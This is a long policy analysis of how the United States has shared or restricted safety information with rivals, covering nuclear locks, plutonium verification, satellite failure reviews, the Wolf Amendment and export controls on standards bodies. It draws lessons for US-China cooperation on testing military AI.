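In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied American decisions about whether to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia, China and Pakistan. The United States had reason to fear an accident or a theft in each country, yet it helped the Soviet Union and Russia far more than China or Pakistan. In Ding's account, how a government can share safety technology depends on how complicated the technology is. It can pass on the idea of a simple lock in a speech, but more complicated technology requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. Experts then need long, close contact on subjects closely related to weapons design, and governments are more likely to allow this if the experts already know and trust one another.

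American and Soviet scientists had built ties before the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1988 they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and many of them worked together again in the 1990s. According to a RAND commentary, American and Chinese AI specialists may need to build relationships now if their governments want the option of closer cooperation later.

Hecker's history supports only part of this explanation. Sixteen years of visits made the 1994 exchange possible. But American officials narrowed the programme even though scientists in both countries knew each other by then and wanted to do more. A congressional report then ended it. Trust between experts seems to help, but it does not protect a programme from politicians who distrust the other country.

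Ding's evidence has other limits. He has only a few cases, the United States is the supplier in all of them, and many of the records are still secret. Scientists usually get on better when their governments do, so it is hard to tell which relationship mattered more. His study explains why governments share safety technology, but it does not measure how many accidents the sharing prevented, and nobody can count the unauthorised launches that a lock stopped.

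### Russia after the Cold War

#### The data that neither side exchanged

In the early 1990s the United States wanted to know how many warheads Russia had and how much plutonium and enriched uranium it held. Russia would expect similar figures in return, but the Atomic Energy Act allowed the United States to share such secrets only for mutual defence. Congress therefore amended the Act in 1992 to let the president publish secret stockpile data if the former Soviet states agreed to do the same, then repealed that power in 1994, according to legislative notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. Hafemeister explains in *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency* that Congress also authorised a formal agreement with Russia for sharing limited secret data useful for monitoring.

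Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1994 that their governments would exchange detailed information on their total stocks of warheads and weapons material. In May 1995 they added plans for each side to monitor the other's stores of material from dismantled warheads. The Americans also wanted visits to production sites and access to production records, but would have excluded the material still inside weapons. The presidents' joint statement, printed in GPO's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1995), required an agreement to protect the information before either side shared any.

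Russia broke off the talks in late 1995, and the two governments never resumed them. Hafemeister reports three reasons from Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist: Russia had a long tradition of secrecy, many American officials did not want Russians in their own facilities, and Washington never offered Moscow enough in return. Congress had already provided a legal route for the exchange, so the secrecy law cannot have been the main cause of the failure.

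#### The warheads that Americans helped secure

Under a programme begun by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar in 1991, the United States asked Russia for much less information. Congress initially allowed the president to move up to $400 million from the defence budget to help secure and dismantle the former Soviet arsenal. The money helped return warheads from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to Russia. It also paid for containers, safer railway wagons and equipment for responding to nuclear accidents. By early 2002 the programme had helped dismantle more than 2,000 strategic missiles and launchers.

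Neither government had to explain how its warheads worked. To build a railway wagon that protects a warhead container from fire and theft, engineers need the container's size and weight, but not a drawing of the warhead inside. The programme did expose some Russian weaknesses, because engineers cannot repair a fence without knowing where the gap is. Russia accepted this partly because it needed the help. When the United States bought uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, an advance payment of $100 million also helped it gain more access for inspections at the plants that processed the uranium.

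### Checking a warhead without revealing its design

Inspectors who watch a warhead being taken apart can learn how to build one. The United States tested this risk between 1967 and 1969 with 40 real warheads and 32 fakes. As expected, its own inspectors, who could watch the work closely, saw classified information. The officials who ran the test concluded that redesigned buildings and equipment could protect that information.

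Under the START I treaty of 1991, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile without seeing them. The host placed an opaque cover over the warheads, with a bulge for each one, and the inspectors counted the bulges. This worked because the treaty limited how many warheads a missile carried, whatever their design.

Checking the plutonium is harder, because a detailed measurement can reveal a warhead's design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. They proposed using an information barrier, a system that measures the plutonium but shows the inspector only a yes or a no.

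Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the design. A check would work like this:

1. The operators calibrate the detectors, measure the background radiation and test the neutron counter on a known source.
2. They put the sealed container into a shielded chamber and press a button. The shielding keeps radio and other signals from getting in or out.
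3. One detector measures gamma rays, whose energies show which kinds of plutonium are present. Another counts the neutrons that plutonium gives off.
4. A very simple computer combines the two measurements to work out the mass of plutonium. It has no hard drive and holds the secret data only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.
5. The computer compares the results with agreed limits and sends a yes or a no through a one-way connection.
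6. If anyone tries to open the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate device cuts the power and the data disappears.

Experts from the two countries and the IAEA agreed on three questions: whether the container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in weapons, and whether the mass is above an agreed minimum. In a hypothetical case, neutron measurements indicate 0.24 kg of plutonium-240 and gamma-ray measurements show that this is 6% of the plutonium, so the total is 0.24 ÷ 0.06, or 4 kg. If the minimum is 2 kg, the container passes without the inspector learning the percentage or the total mass.

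Yes-or-no answers can still give away a secret if the inspector may choose the questions. An inspector who knew that the mass was below 8 kg could ask whether it was above 4 kg, then whether it was above 2 or 6 kg, depending on the first answer, and so on. Each answer would halve the range, and ten answers would fix the mass to within about 8 grams. The two sides therefore have to agree on the limit beforehand and not change it.

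The harder problem is getting both sides to trust the machine. The host fears that it will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to give the right answers. Langner and colleagues proposed an open mode, in which the inspector could see the raw data while the machine measured unclassified plutonium. The equipment would work the same way in secret mode, so a good result in the open test would be evidence that the secret measurements also worked. But unclassified samples may differ greatly from warhead parts. The builders of two American prototypes also found that some faults appeared only in secret mode, when they could not see the data they needed to diagnose them.

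The system did not prove that the plutonium came from a warhead. Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA office responsible for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the governments considered checking this but decided it would raise far greater security problems. He reports that the joint working group found no technical obstacle to inspections, and that Russia and the United States were close to a model agreement by late 2001. The new Bush and Putin administrations then lost interest. In a later conference summary, Shea wrote that they had decided to "call it a success, and walk away". Scientists kept working and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still serve as a basis for inspections.

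### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The six levels of disclosure fit the nuclear cases roughly as follows.

| Case | What one side shared or sought | Level | Main obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | The idea of a coded lock | 1–2 | None serious | Soviet locks followed, but the American influence is uncertain |
| China, 1982 | Help with PALs | Up to 6 | Officials cited the treaty | Refusal; Russia may have helped later |
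| China, 1994–1999 | Ways to guard and track nuclear material | 3 | Politics | Weapons laboratories stopped; civilian institutes later resumed |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Security equipment; PALs considered | 3; up to 6 for PALs | Law and suspicion on both sides | Equipment delivered, no American PALs |
| US-Russian data talks, 1994–1995 | Secret figures on warheads and material | 4 | Politics, after Congress changed the law | No exchange |
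| Nunn-Lugar, from 1991 | Security equipment and access to sites | 3, and some 5 | Russian secrecy, eased by money | Warheads moved, missiles and launchers dismantled |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | A way to check plutonium, with yes-or-no results | 3–4 | Politics | Prototypes but no inspections |

Some military AI could have a close equivalent of a PAL. An armed patrol boat might carry a switch between its software and its gun that prevents firing until an officer sends a code. The US Navy could describe the switch to the Chinese navy, which could then design its own, without describing the boat's ship-recognition software. McNaughton similarly described the nuclear lock without describing a warhead.

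But the switch would not help if an officer unlocked the gun and the software then mistook a fishing boat for a frigate. The same model has to recognise both, so the software's safety is part of its design, which makes it more like a one-point-safe warhead than a PAL. Explaining how to make the software safe could mean explaining how it works.

An information barrier could, in principle, test such software without exposing it. The host would load the model into a sealed computer, which would run it on an agreed set of images of ships in fog and show the inspector only whether the error rate was below a limit. The inspector would also need a way to confirm that the model being tested was the one on the boats. A host that knew the images in advance could train the model to pass. If the inspector chose them in secret, the host might worry that he was searching for images that fooled the software,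 and would have to restrict how many he could test.

A safe model is also much harder to define than weapons plutonium. Both governments can measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes, but a model that recognises ships well in fog may fail in glare or when a crew rearranges its deck lights. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a container that passes a test in March will still pass in June if nobody has broken its seals. A navy could update the software on its boats several times between those dates, and each update could require a new test.

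## What happened when safety information about satellites and missile defence was restricted?

An American engineer who helps a Chinese institute find out why its tests give misleading results may break the law even if she never describes an American weapon. In 1996, engineers from two American satellite makers gave similar help after a Chinese rocket carrying an American satellite crashed. Their companies later agreed to penalties totalling $52 million, part of which the government suspended. Congress tightened satellite controls and later restricted contact with China's space programme.

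### The Intelsat 708 review

On 15 February 1996 a Long March 3B rocket took off from Xichang, in south-west China, carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite made by the American company Loral. The rocket tipped over before it cleared the launch tower, hit a hillside after 22 seconds and destroyed a village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, but other estimates are as high as 100.

China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sold the launch, blamed a broken wire in the part of the guidance system that senses which way is up. Insurers wanted an independent review before they would cover more launches, so Great Wall asked a Loral executive, Wah Lim, to chair one. His committee included engineers from Loral, its American competitor Hughes and several European and American organisations. The committee met in California and Beijing in April and May.

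The committee told Great Wall that its explanation did not account for the data the rocket had broadcast in flight. It named two other locations where the fault might be and recommended testing all three. Great Wall began testing one of the two new locations around 20 May, ten days after it received the committee's report, and eventually traced the crash to deteriorated wiring joints in an amplifier there. The 200-page report also recommended stricter quality control, tougher tests of the electronics and better protection for people near the launch site.

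Loral had licences for the launch but not for a failure review, and one of its managers told the committee this at the first meeting. He also said members could discuss anything in the public domain. State Department officials later said this was wrong, because an experienced engineer can provide a defense service using only public information. No US official saw the report before a Loral engineer faxed it to Beijing. A Pentagon analyst found out about it from a trade newspaper.

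### Why the government treated a rocket repair as help with missiles

Satellite launchers and long-range missiles need similar guidance systems, and some of the same Chinese organisations worked on both. In 1996, the CIA told the State Department that the report gave away no significant missile technology. The Pentagon concluded in 1997 that the review was likely to make China's ballistic missiles more reliable. A team from several agencies that looked at the case again in 1998 was most concerned that Chinese engineers had learned how Western engineers diagnose a failure, a skill they could use on any missile.

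Most of what the committee shared was about test methods, which are level three. The weakness it discussed was in China's rocket, not in an American system.

The help probably sped up the repair. In April 1997 Chinese engineers announced 44 corrective actions, which covered all the committee's recommendations. Only two of them had clearly been on a list China presented before the committee met. Loral insisted that none of the improvements came from its participation.

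Chinese rockets then became much more reliable. The Congressional Research Service (2003) counted 28 successful launches in a row after the failures of 1992, 1995 and 1996. If each launch had carried a 10% risk of failure, a run that long would have had only about a 5% chance. The improvement was therefore probably real, but China's space industry had also overhauled its own quality control, and the launch record isn't enough to separate the two causes. It is even weaker evidence about missiles, because the Long March guidance unit would have needed strengthening before it could work on a mobile missile, and China might have had a better unit available.

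### The settlements

In a 2002 agreement with the U.S. Department of State, Loral accepted a $20 million penalty, part of which was set aside for improving compliance. The company neither admitted nor denied the charges, according to the customs service's *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine*.

Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in March 2003. The settlement covered the Intelsat 708 review as well as an earlier review of a 1995 crash and other dealings with China. SpaceNews reported that the companies would pay $20 million in cash and that the other $12 million was suspended. According to SpaceDaily (2003), the total included a $4 million credit for money they had already spent. The Arms Control Association reported that Lockheed Martin had settled a separate case for $13 million in 2000 over a technical assessment of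 a Chinese rocket motor.

The Hughes case suggests that one agency's approval may not settle whether a company can legally share safety information. According to The Space Review, the Commerce Department had reviewed a failure analysis and decided that an existing licence allowed its transfer to China, but it was later unclear whether Commerce had the authority to decide this. An AI company could face the same problem if Commerce approved an exchange about testing and the State Department later called it a defense service.

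Permission for the Intelsat review would have been hard to get. The Pentagon said afterwards that it would have opposed a licence, and the State Department had removed failure analysis from Loral's licences for two other launches. But the committee never asked whether it could send the advice on protecting villagers separately from the advice on guidance.

### What the satellite controls did

Congress responded to the controversy by returning export control of all commercial satellites to the State Department from 15 March 1999. This put television satellites under the ITAR, the same rules that applied to missiles. In early 2013 Congress let the president relax these controls, and in 2014 the government returned most commercial satellites and their parts to the Commerce Department's list, but the ban on exporting them to China remained.

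American manufacturers lost business after 1999. By one widely quoted estimate, their share of the world commercial satellite market fell from about 83% before the change to 50% a few years later. In a 2007 government survey, companies blamed export controls for roughly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales.

Neither figure isolates the effect of the law. In the late 1990s American companies were building large fleets of satellites for mobile phones, and their market share would probably have fallen anyway when those orders ended. European manufacturers had also merged into stronger competitors. The companies in the survey were estimating their own losses and wanted looser rules. The clearest evidence is a satellite model that a French-led manufacturer designed without ITAR-controlled parts so that a Chinese rocket could launch it. China bought one, which went into orbit in 2007. In that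 case the controls helped a foreign competitor and did not keep the satellite from China.

The controls also kept American satellites, and most foreign satellites with American parts, off Chinese rockets. China lost launch business as a result, but its space programme kept growing. CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026) credits the programme with a modern space station and the first soil samples from the far side of the moon, and reports that China plans a permanent lunar settlement by 2040.

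Critics of the controls say that isolation pushed China to build everything itself, while supporters can answer that China would have advanced faster with American help. Both could be right. China approved its crewed space programme in 1992, before the crash and the stricter rules, so it was already seeking independence. Nobody can observe how far it would have got with American technology.

### The Wolf Amendment

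In April 2011 Congress restricted contact with China as well as exports. Frank Wolf, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, added a provision to a spending law. The provision barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from spending money "to participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China", or with a Chinese-owned company, unless a later law specifically allowed it.

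OSTP broke the rule within a month. In May 2011 its director took part in two sets of talks with Chinese officials in Washington, and the office hosted a dinner for them. In *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, Armstrong (2011) explained to a House subcommittee why the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which gives Congress legal opinions on federal spending, had found a violation. The talks and dinner had cost OSTP about $3,500, including nine employees' time. Congress had made no money available for them, so OSTP had also violated the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend more than Congress has provided.

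The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy did not deny breaking the ban on talks with China. It argued that Congress could not stop the president from choosing his own diplomats, and the Justice Department agreed. The Government Accountability Office took no position on that question, and no court had decided it. The ban covered complaints as well as cooperation, since one purpose of the talks had been to persuade China to drop policies that hurt American companies.

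House appropriators then proposed cutting OSTP's budget by more than half (*House Appropriators Chastise, Cut OSTP Because of China Dealings*). Congress settled on a smaller cut and renewed the restriction for 2012 (Congressional Research Service, *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy*, 2012).

Later versions added a way to get permission. NASA or OSTP must consult the FBI and certify that the activity poses no risk of giving China access to technology, data or other information that matters to national or economic security, and that it will not involve knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found directly involved in human rights violations. The agency must send the certification to Congress and the FBI at least 30 days before the activity, along with its purpose, agenda, main participants, place and time.

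#### Does it still cover the White House science office?

The spending law for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed on 23 January, kept the restriction on OSTP, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). That fiscal year ended on 30 September, but The News International's *Trump signs stopgap funding bill to prevent government shutdown ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that a temporary law keeps agencies running until 11 December. Such laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the restriction very probably still applies. congress.wiki (2025) describes a bill that would end the need for yearly renewal and add the National Space Council to the agencies covered.

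This matters for the AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026. The restriction did not apply to the Treasury and the State Department, which convened one of the 2011 meetings, but OSTP still broke the law by taking part. If the Treasury leads the AI talks and invites the president's science adviser, his office will need a certification or will have to rely on the Justice Department's view of the Constitution. The required thirty days' notice can be given before a planned meeting but not before a call about an AI incident that began an hour ago.

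The White House budget office has proposed a rule changing the conditions on federal grants, which could extend similar limits to university research. The rule would in effect apply the Wolf Amendment to every federal agency and to scientists who receive federal money, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (Global Times, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper's summary of a *Washington Post* article. The temporary spending law blocks the rule while that law is in force (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). If the rule takes effect afterwards, an academic with a federal grant could lose much of her freedom to study AI testing with Chinese colleagues, even when the export rules allow it.

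### What still passed between the two countries

The Wolf Amendment covers bilateral activities, so NASA and Chinese scientists can still meet at international conferences. Officials have sometimes been stricter than the law. In 2013 NASA cited the amendment when it turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on distant planets. Wolf objected that the amendment did not apply to multinational meetings, and NASA reversed the decision.

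NASA has also worked with China directly. In 2019 they shared information so that an American lunar orbiter could observe a Chinese probe's landing site. In 2021 China gave NASA orbital data for its new Mars spacecraft so that NASA could check for possible collisions with its own spacecraft.

Satellite collision warnings are the most regular exchange of safety information. The US military tracks satellites and debris with radar and telescopes, and warns other operators, including China's, when two objects may come too close. It used to send the warnings to China through diplomats. By the end of 2014 China had asked to receive them directly, which saved time. A warning identifies the objects and gives the time of closest approach and the expected distance between them. It does not reveal how either satellite works, although very precise figures could show how well the United States can track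 objects.

Despite the warnings, China and the United States had a dispute in 2021. China told the United Nations that its space station had twice moved to avoid satellites belonging to the American company SpaceX. The United States replied that neither approach had met its threshold for an emergency warning. China said its emails had gone unanswered. The two countries could legally exchange the information, but they had not agreed on what counted as a dangerous approach or made sure that someone would reply.

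Communication has since improved in at least one case. In October 2025, NASA official Alvin Drew said that China's space agency had for the first time contacted NASA about a possible collision, suggesting that the American satellite stay on course while the Chinese one moved.

### Missile defence and Russia

From 2009 the Obama administration tried to convince Russia that the interceptors it planned to place in Europe could not stop Russian long-range missiles. One option was to tell Russia how fast the interceptors travel when their engines burn out. An interceptor that is too slow cannot catch a long-range missile, so the figure would have supported the American argument. Opponents in Congress feared that Russia could use the figure to work out how to evade the interceptors, or pass it to others.

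The defence authorisation act for 2012 required the president to give Congress 60 days' notice, with a detailed description, before sharing classified missile-defence information with Russia. Obama signed it but said he would not let the requirement interfere with his authority over foreign affairs. Congress tightened the limits in stages, and a 2015 law barred the use of defence funds to give Russia data including burnout speeds, with an exception for early warning of missile launches.

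The data could not resolve Russia's objections. Russia wanted a legally binding guarantee that the missile defence system would never threaten its nuclear forces, and it pointed out that the United States could replace the existing interceptors with faster ones. It also proposed a joint system in which it would defend part of Europe, but NATO refused. In March 2013 the United States cancelled the fastest interceptor planned for Europe, which had worried Moscow most, but Russia still demanded the guarantee. Cooperation ended after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

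The 2015 ban came too late to explain the failure. The 60-day rule could have delayed a disclosure but did not forbid one. Congress's hostility may still have mattered by persuading Moscow that no president could deliver a lasting agreement. A binding treaty guarantee would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and removing every limit on sharing data would not have secured it.

#### The warning centre that never opened

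In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a research rocket launched from Norway and could not rule out an American attack. The alert reached President Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would together compare what their warning systems detected. Each side would report the time and area of a launch, the general type of missile, its direction and where it would probably land, but would not have to share the raw data from its satellites and radars. Officers from both countries had already worked this way in Colorado around New Year 2000, in case a computer fault caused a false alarm.

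The centre never opened. The two governments could not agree on whether Russia would tax American equipment or who would be liable for damage. Relations then worsened, and attempts to revive the plan in 2007 and 2009 failed. The two sides had settled what to share before they signed, so secrecy was not the main obstacle.

### Lessons for AI incident reports and test results

Suppose a Chinese uncrewed patrol boat turns towards an American destroyer and ignores its radio calls. The US Navy could tell China when and where this happened and how fast the boat was going. This would resemble a collision warning and would reveal little except how accurately the destroyer had tracked the boat. If American engineers then suggested that the boat's tracking software was at fault, not its camera, and proposed tests to check, they would be doing what the Intelsat committee did. An incident channel can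 send the alert at once and leave any diagnosis to a separate decision.

Diagnostic help could be more useful for AI than it was for rockets. Replacing a faulty amplifier repairs one guidance system, but a new method for finding why recognition software fails might work on boats, aircraft and missiles. The 1998 review team's worry about Western diagnostic methods would then apply more strongly to AI, though less so to methods that researchers have already published.

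Warnings about AI would also be harder to produce than warnings about satellites. The United States can track a Chinese satellite and predict its position without China's help. It can also track an autonomous patrol boat, but it cannot see a software fault before the boat malfunctions. If the fault is in an American boat, only the United States may know about it, and a useful warning could tell China how to trigger it.

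The missile-defence talks are a better guide to sharing test results. Russia doubted that it could judge the next decade's interceptors by the speed of current ones, and software changes faster than interceptors do. If the US Navy told China that US boats could not recognise a certain class of frigate and so could not attack it, an update the following week could make the statement false. To reassure China for longer, the navy would have to give notice of relevant updates or accept a limit on what the software may do.

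## How have export controls affected technical standards written with Chinese companies?

A country can share a test method with a rival by writing it into a technical standard, a document that anyone can buy or download. American and Chinese engineers have written telecommunications standards together for decades. In May 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei, and many American engineers no longer knew whether they were allowed to speak at standards meetings. It took the department three rules and five years to resolve the question.

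### How a contribution can become an export

Suppose an American engineer wants the next mobile phone standard to use her employer's method of passing a call from one mast to another. She submits a proposal, called a contribution, to a working group of 3GPP, the partnership of regional standards organisations that writes the 4G and 5G specifications. Engineers from competing companies ask for measurements, point out faults and propose their own methods. The group revises the text until it reaches a consensus, and 3GPP publishes the result.

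At ISO and IEC, two of the largest international standards organisations, national delegations draft the text and each country has one vote. At the IEEE, the engineers' association that develops the Wi-Fi standards, members take part as individual professionals, though many speak for their employers.

The published standard is outside the EAR, but much of the discussion that leads to it is never published. An engineer arguing for one method might explain why the alternative dropped calls in her company's laboratory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) states that technology can take the form of "written or oral communication", so her explanation may need an export licence if the standards group includes someone from a company on the Entity List.

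### The Huawei listing

On 16 May 2019 BIS added the telecommunications equipment maker Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List. Huawei's engineers belonged to many of the groups where American companies wrote standards. A temporary licence published six days later let Americans keep working with them on 5G in recognised standards bodies but did not mention other standards. By late June, more than two dozen US-based standards groups had asked the Commerce Department to exempt their work, according to *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions* (Hill, 2019).

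BIS made the confusion worse in August. It listed another 46 Huawei affiliates and removed the 5G clause, saying existing exclusions were enough. It also posted a two-page advisory opinion. *Standards Bodies Are Under Friendly Fire in the War on Huawei* (Schwartz, 2020) reports that the opinion required a licence for many ordinary activities involving Huawei, including non-public working groups and demonstrations.

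Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, describes how standards bodies reacted to the export control on Huawei. Some expelled the company. Others opened all their meetings to the public so that anything said there would count as published, but companies then said less because they did not want outsiders to learn their plans. Many kept Huawei as a member and stopped American companies from taking part in any work it was directly involved in. The Americans therefore went quiet when Huawei joined a call, and its engineers could argue for their proposals unopposed by their American competitors.

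#### The IEEE's eleven days

The IEEE had separate guidance for its standards work, but its general guidance shows how broadly a cautious lawyer might read the export controls. On 22 May 2019 the IEEE told members that even an email or a conversation could count as a transfer to a listed company. People from such companies could not order an IEEE coffee mug from the United States. They also could not review papers until the IEEE had accepted them, which excluded them from most of the review process.

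siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers* reports that the China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division. The South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees* reports that the US government then clarified that export controls did not apply to IEEE's publishing. On 2 June, IEEE let Huawei employees review papers again, but still advised members to consult a lawyer about private technical conversations (IEEE, 2019).

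### Three corrections

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) withdrew the August opinion and let Americans release low-level technology to Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates while writing or revising a standard. "Low-level" means technology subject to the EAR that is either not on the Commerce control list or on it only for anti-terrorism reasons. According to the Commerce Department, Huawei could have received this technology without a licence before its listing.

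The 2020 rule applied only to Huawei, although other listed companies were writing standards. One was iFlytek, a Chinese AI company that BIS listed in October 2019 over abuses in Xinjiang. At the time it was leading an ISO/IEC technical report on computational approaches to AI, published in December 2021. An American who discussed unpublished technology with that project's leaders had no standards exemption.

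The rule also covered only formal consensus bodies. The O-RAN Alliance, a newer group that writes specifications for mobile networks, probably did not qualify because its founding companies could veto decisions. In 2021 Nokia, a Finnish company with a large American business, temporarily stopped contributing to the alliance. Light Reading's *O-RAN Alliance made safer for US firms in controversial new rules* (2022) attributes the pause to Nokia's apparent worry about three Chinese members under US restrictions.

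In September 2022 BIS extended the exemption to everyone on the Entity List and added low-level software and some encryption technology. It also based eligibility on the activity rather than on which organisation was involved, so the O-RAN Alliance was covered. But the exemption lifted only the Entity List's licence requirement. Controls on military users still applied, so companies had to keep checking who else was taking part. One organisation told BIS that its lawyers would probably keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.

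The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) went further and placed the same technology and software outside the EAR when someone releases them for a standard that is published or intended for publication. This removed the need to check whether a Chinese participant was a military user. The rule also covers work after publication, such as testing whether products meet the standard.

| Rule | What Americans may release without a licence | Condition | What it leaves out |
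|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Low-level technology, to Huawei and its listed affiliates | Writing or revising a standard in a formal consensus body | Software, other listed companies, less formal groups |
| September 2022 | Low-level technology and software, and some encryption technology, to anyone on the Entity List | The group intends to publish the standard | Other EAR controls, including those on military users; mandatory standards |
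| July 2024 | The same material, to any user the EAR restrict | The standard is published, or the group intends to publish it | More sensitive technology, unpublished standards, anything under the ITAR |

BIS partly justified the 2024 rule by citing the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air safety, where American and Russian officials both help write standards. Some commenters also raised security concerns, and one warned that listed Chinese companies might not share the software vulnerabilities they discovered if they were shut out of standards groups. The rule helps when companies discuss vulnerabilities as part of work on a standard, but it less clearly covers a group that meets only to exchange incident reports.

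The 2024 rule helps a company that sells cattle-counting software to ranchers much more than one that makes military drones. If the software company's know-how about testing in fog is low-level technology, its engineers can explain it to a standards group that includes a Chinese military institute, though the company must still comply with the separate limits on supporting Chinese military intelligence. The drone maker's know-how probably falls under the ITAR, which have no similar exception for standards work.

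### Did the controls give China more influence?

In December 2021, the Telecommunications Industry Association warned that the controls might break up the global system and spread Chinese standards, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Controls Contributing to Proliferation of Chinese Tech Standards, Industry Says* (2021). BIS, which wrote the controls, largely accepted the argument. In 2024 it wrote that American companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and that some bodies had come to see the United States as a less than ideal place to meet. However, BIS relied heavily on comments from companies and standards groups that wanted looser rules.

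There is less evidence that China gained what the Americans lost. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) examined attendance at 3GPP, the IEEE's Wi-Fi group and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet protocols. Huawei had become the largest single participant in each, but people from Western countries were still a clear majority. Chinese participants also made up a smaller share of chairs than of attendees.

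China is strongest at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency whose members are governments. Exovera's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022), a study for the US government's standards institute, counted 951 contributions to the ITU since 2012 on the "internet of things" (everyday devices with network connections). China wrote 403 of them and the United States wrote 2. The United States generally puts much less effort into the ITU than China does, so a 2019 export control cannot be the main cause of this gap. Chinese local governments also pay companies to take part in standards work, and some experts complained to Exovera's sources that many of the Chinese proposals were poor.

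In one area of 5G where both countries were very active, China submitted 374 contributions to the ITU and the United States submitted 134. But 31 of the 70 documents in progress had American editors, and 14 had Chinese editors. The United States could still block proposals it opposed. In December 2020, more than a year after the listing, an ITU study group refused to start work on Huawei's proposed internet protocol and banned discussion of it until March 2022.

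Huawei's submissions on 5G security at 3GPP fell from 385 in 2019 to 253 in 2020, according to the company's own figures, cited by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work. The fall may just reflect the stage that 5G had reached, but it does not suggest that Huawei rushed to contribute more when others went quiet. The company did find ways around its isolation. The listing covered its foreign affiliates but not its American research arm, Futurewei, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) accuses of acting as its proxy. When Huawei dropped off the Internet Society's membership list in 2020, Futurewei joined.

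None of these sources compares American contributions before and after May 2019, which would be needed to test the industry's claim. The controls probably reduced American companies' influence to some extent between 2019 and 2022, especially in newer groups that the first correction did not cover. But Chinese participation had been growing since long before 2019, and the 2024 rule removed most of the legal reason for Americans to stay silent about civilian technology.

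### The ISO/IEC committee on AI

ISO and IEC created a joint committee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018, and its first chair worked for Huawei at the time. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes equal voting, so neither the United States nor China can push a standard through alone. American companies and researchers work through a national committee, while a Chinese government institute, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, organises much of China's participation.

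SC 42 mostly covers levels two and three (vocabulary and test methods). Its standards define AI terms and describe how to measure the performance of classification software and how to assess whether a neural network still works when its input changes slightly. All of these would help someone test whether a patrol boat's software can distinguish a frigate from a fishing boat.

SC 42 covers AI in general and does not exclude military use. Its standard for managing AI applies to any organisation, including a navy. But the committee has no working group on weapons and does not write tests for them.

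Chinese organisations with military ties already take part in related standards work. Exovera found that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which it describes as well known for supporting Chinese weapons development, led an ISO/IEC project on emotion-recognition software. Exovera could not find out what such institutes had argued for, because ISO does not publish who wrote what.

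### Where military testing standards are made

Armed forces usually write their own rules for testing AI. A Pentagon directive requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and the British defence ministry has its own policy on dependable AI. The Chinese military has a separate system of national military standards, many of them unpublished.

Allies also write some standards together. In 2022 NATO created a board on data and AI, which began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO publishes some of its safety standards, including one on the airworthiness of military drones, so Chinese engineers can read them even though they did not help write them.

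The closest cooperation involves sharing much more than a standard would contain. In an April 2023 trial in England, American, British and Australian forces used a joint group of AI-equipped drones and vehicles to find military targets. They retrained models in flight and exchanged them, which is level six. Since September 2024, an ITAR exemption has let the three countries exchange much of their military technology without individual licences.

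No existing body seems suited to writing an American-Chinese standard for testing military AI. Diplomats from both countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, but they negotiate rules, not test procedures. The American and Chinese navies both belong to the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, which in 2014 adopted a code covering signals and manoeuvres for unplanned encounters at sea. The symposium could in principle extend the code to uncrewed boats, but it would have to find software testers, and the American ones would still need to comply with the ITAR.

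#### The network of AI institutes

Several governments have created institutes to test advanced civilian AI models. In November 2024 the institutes launched an international network in San Francisco, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as founding members. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

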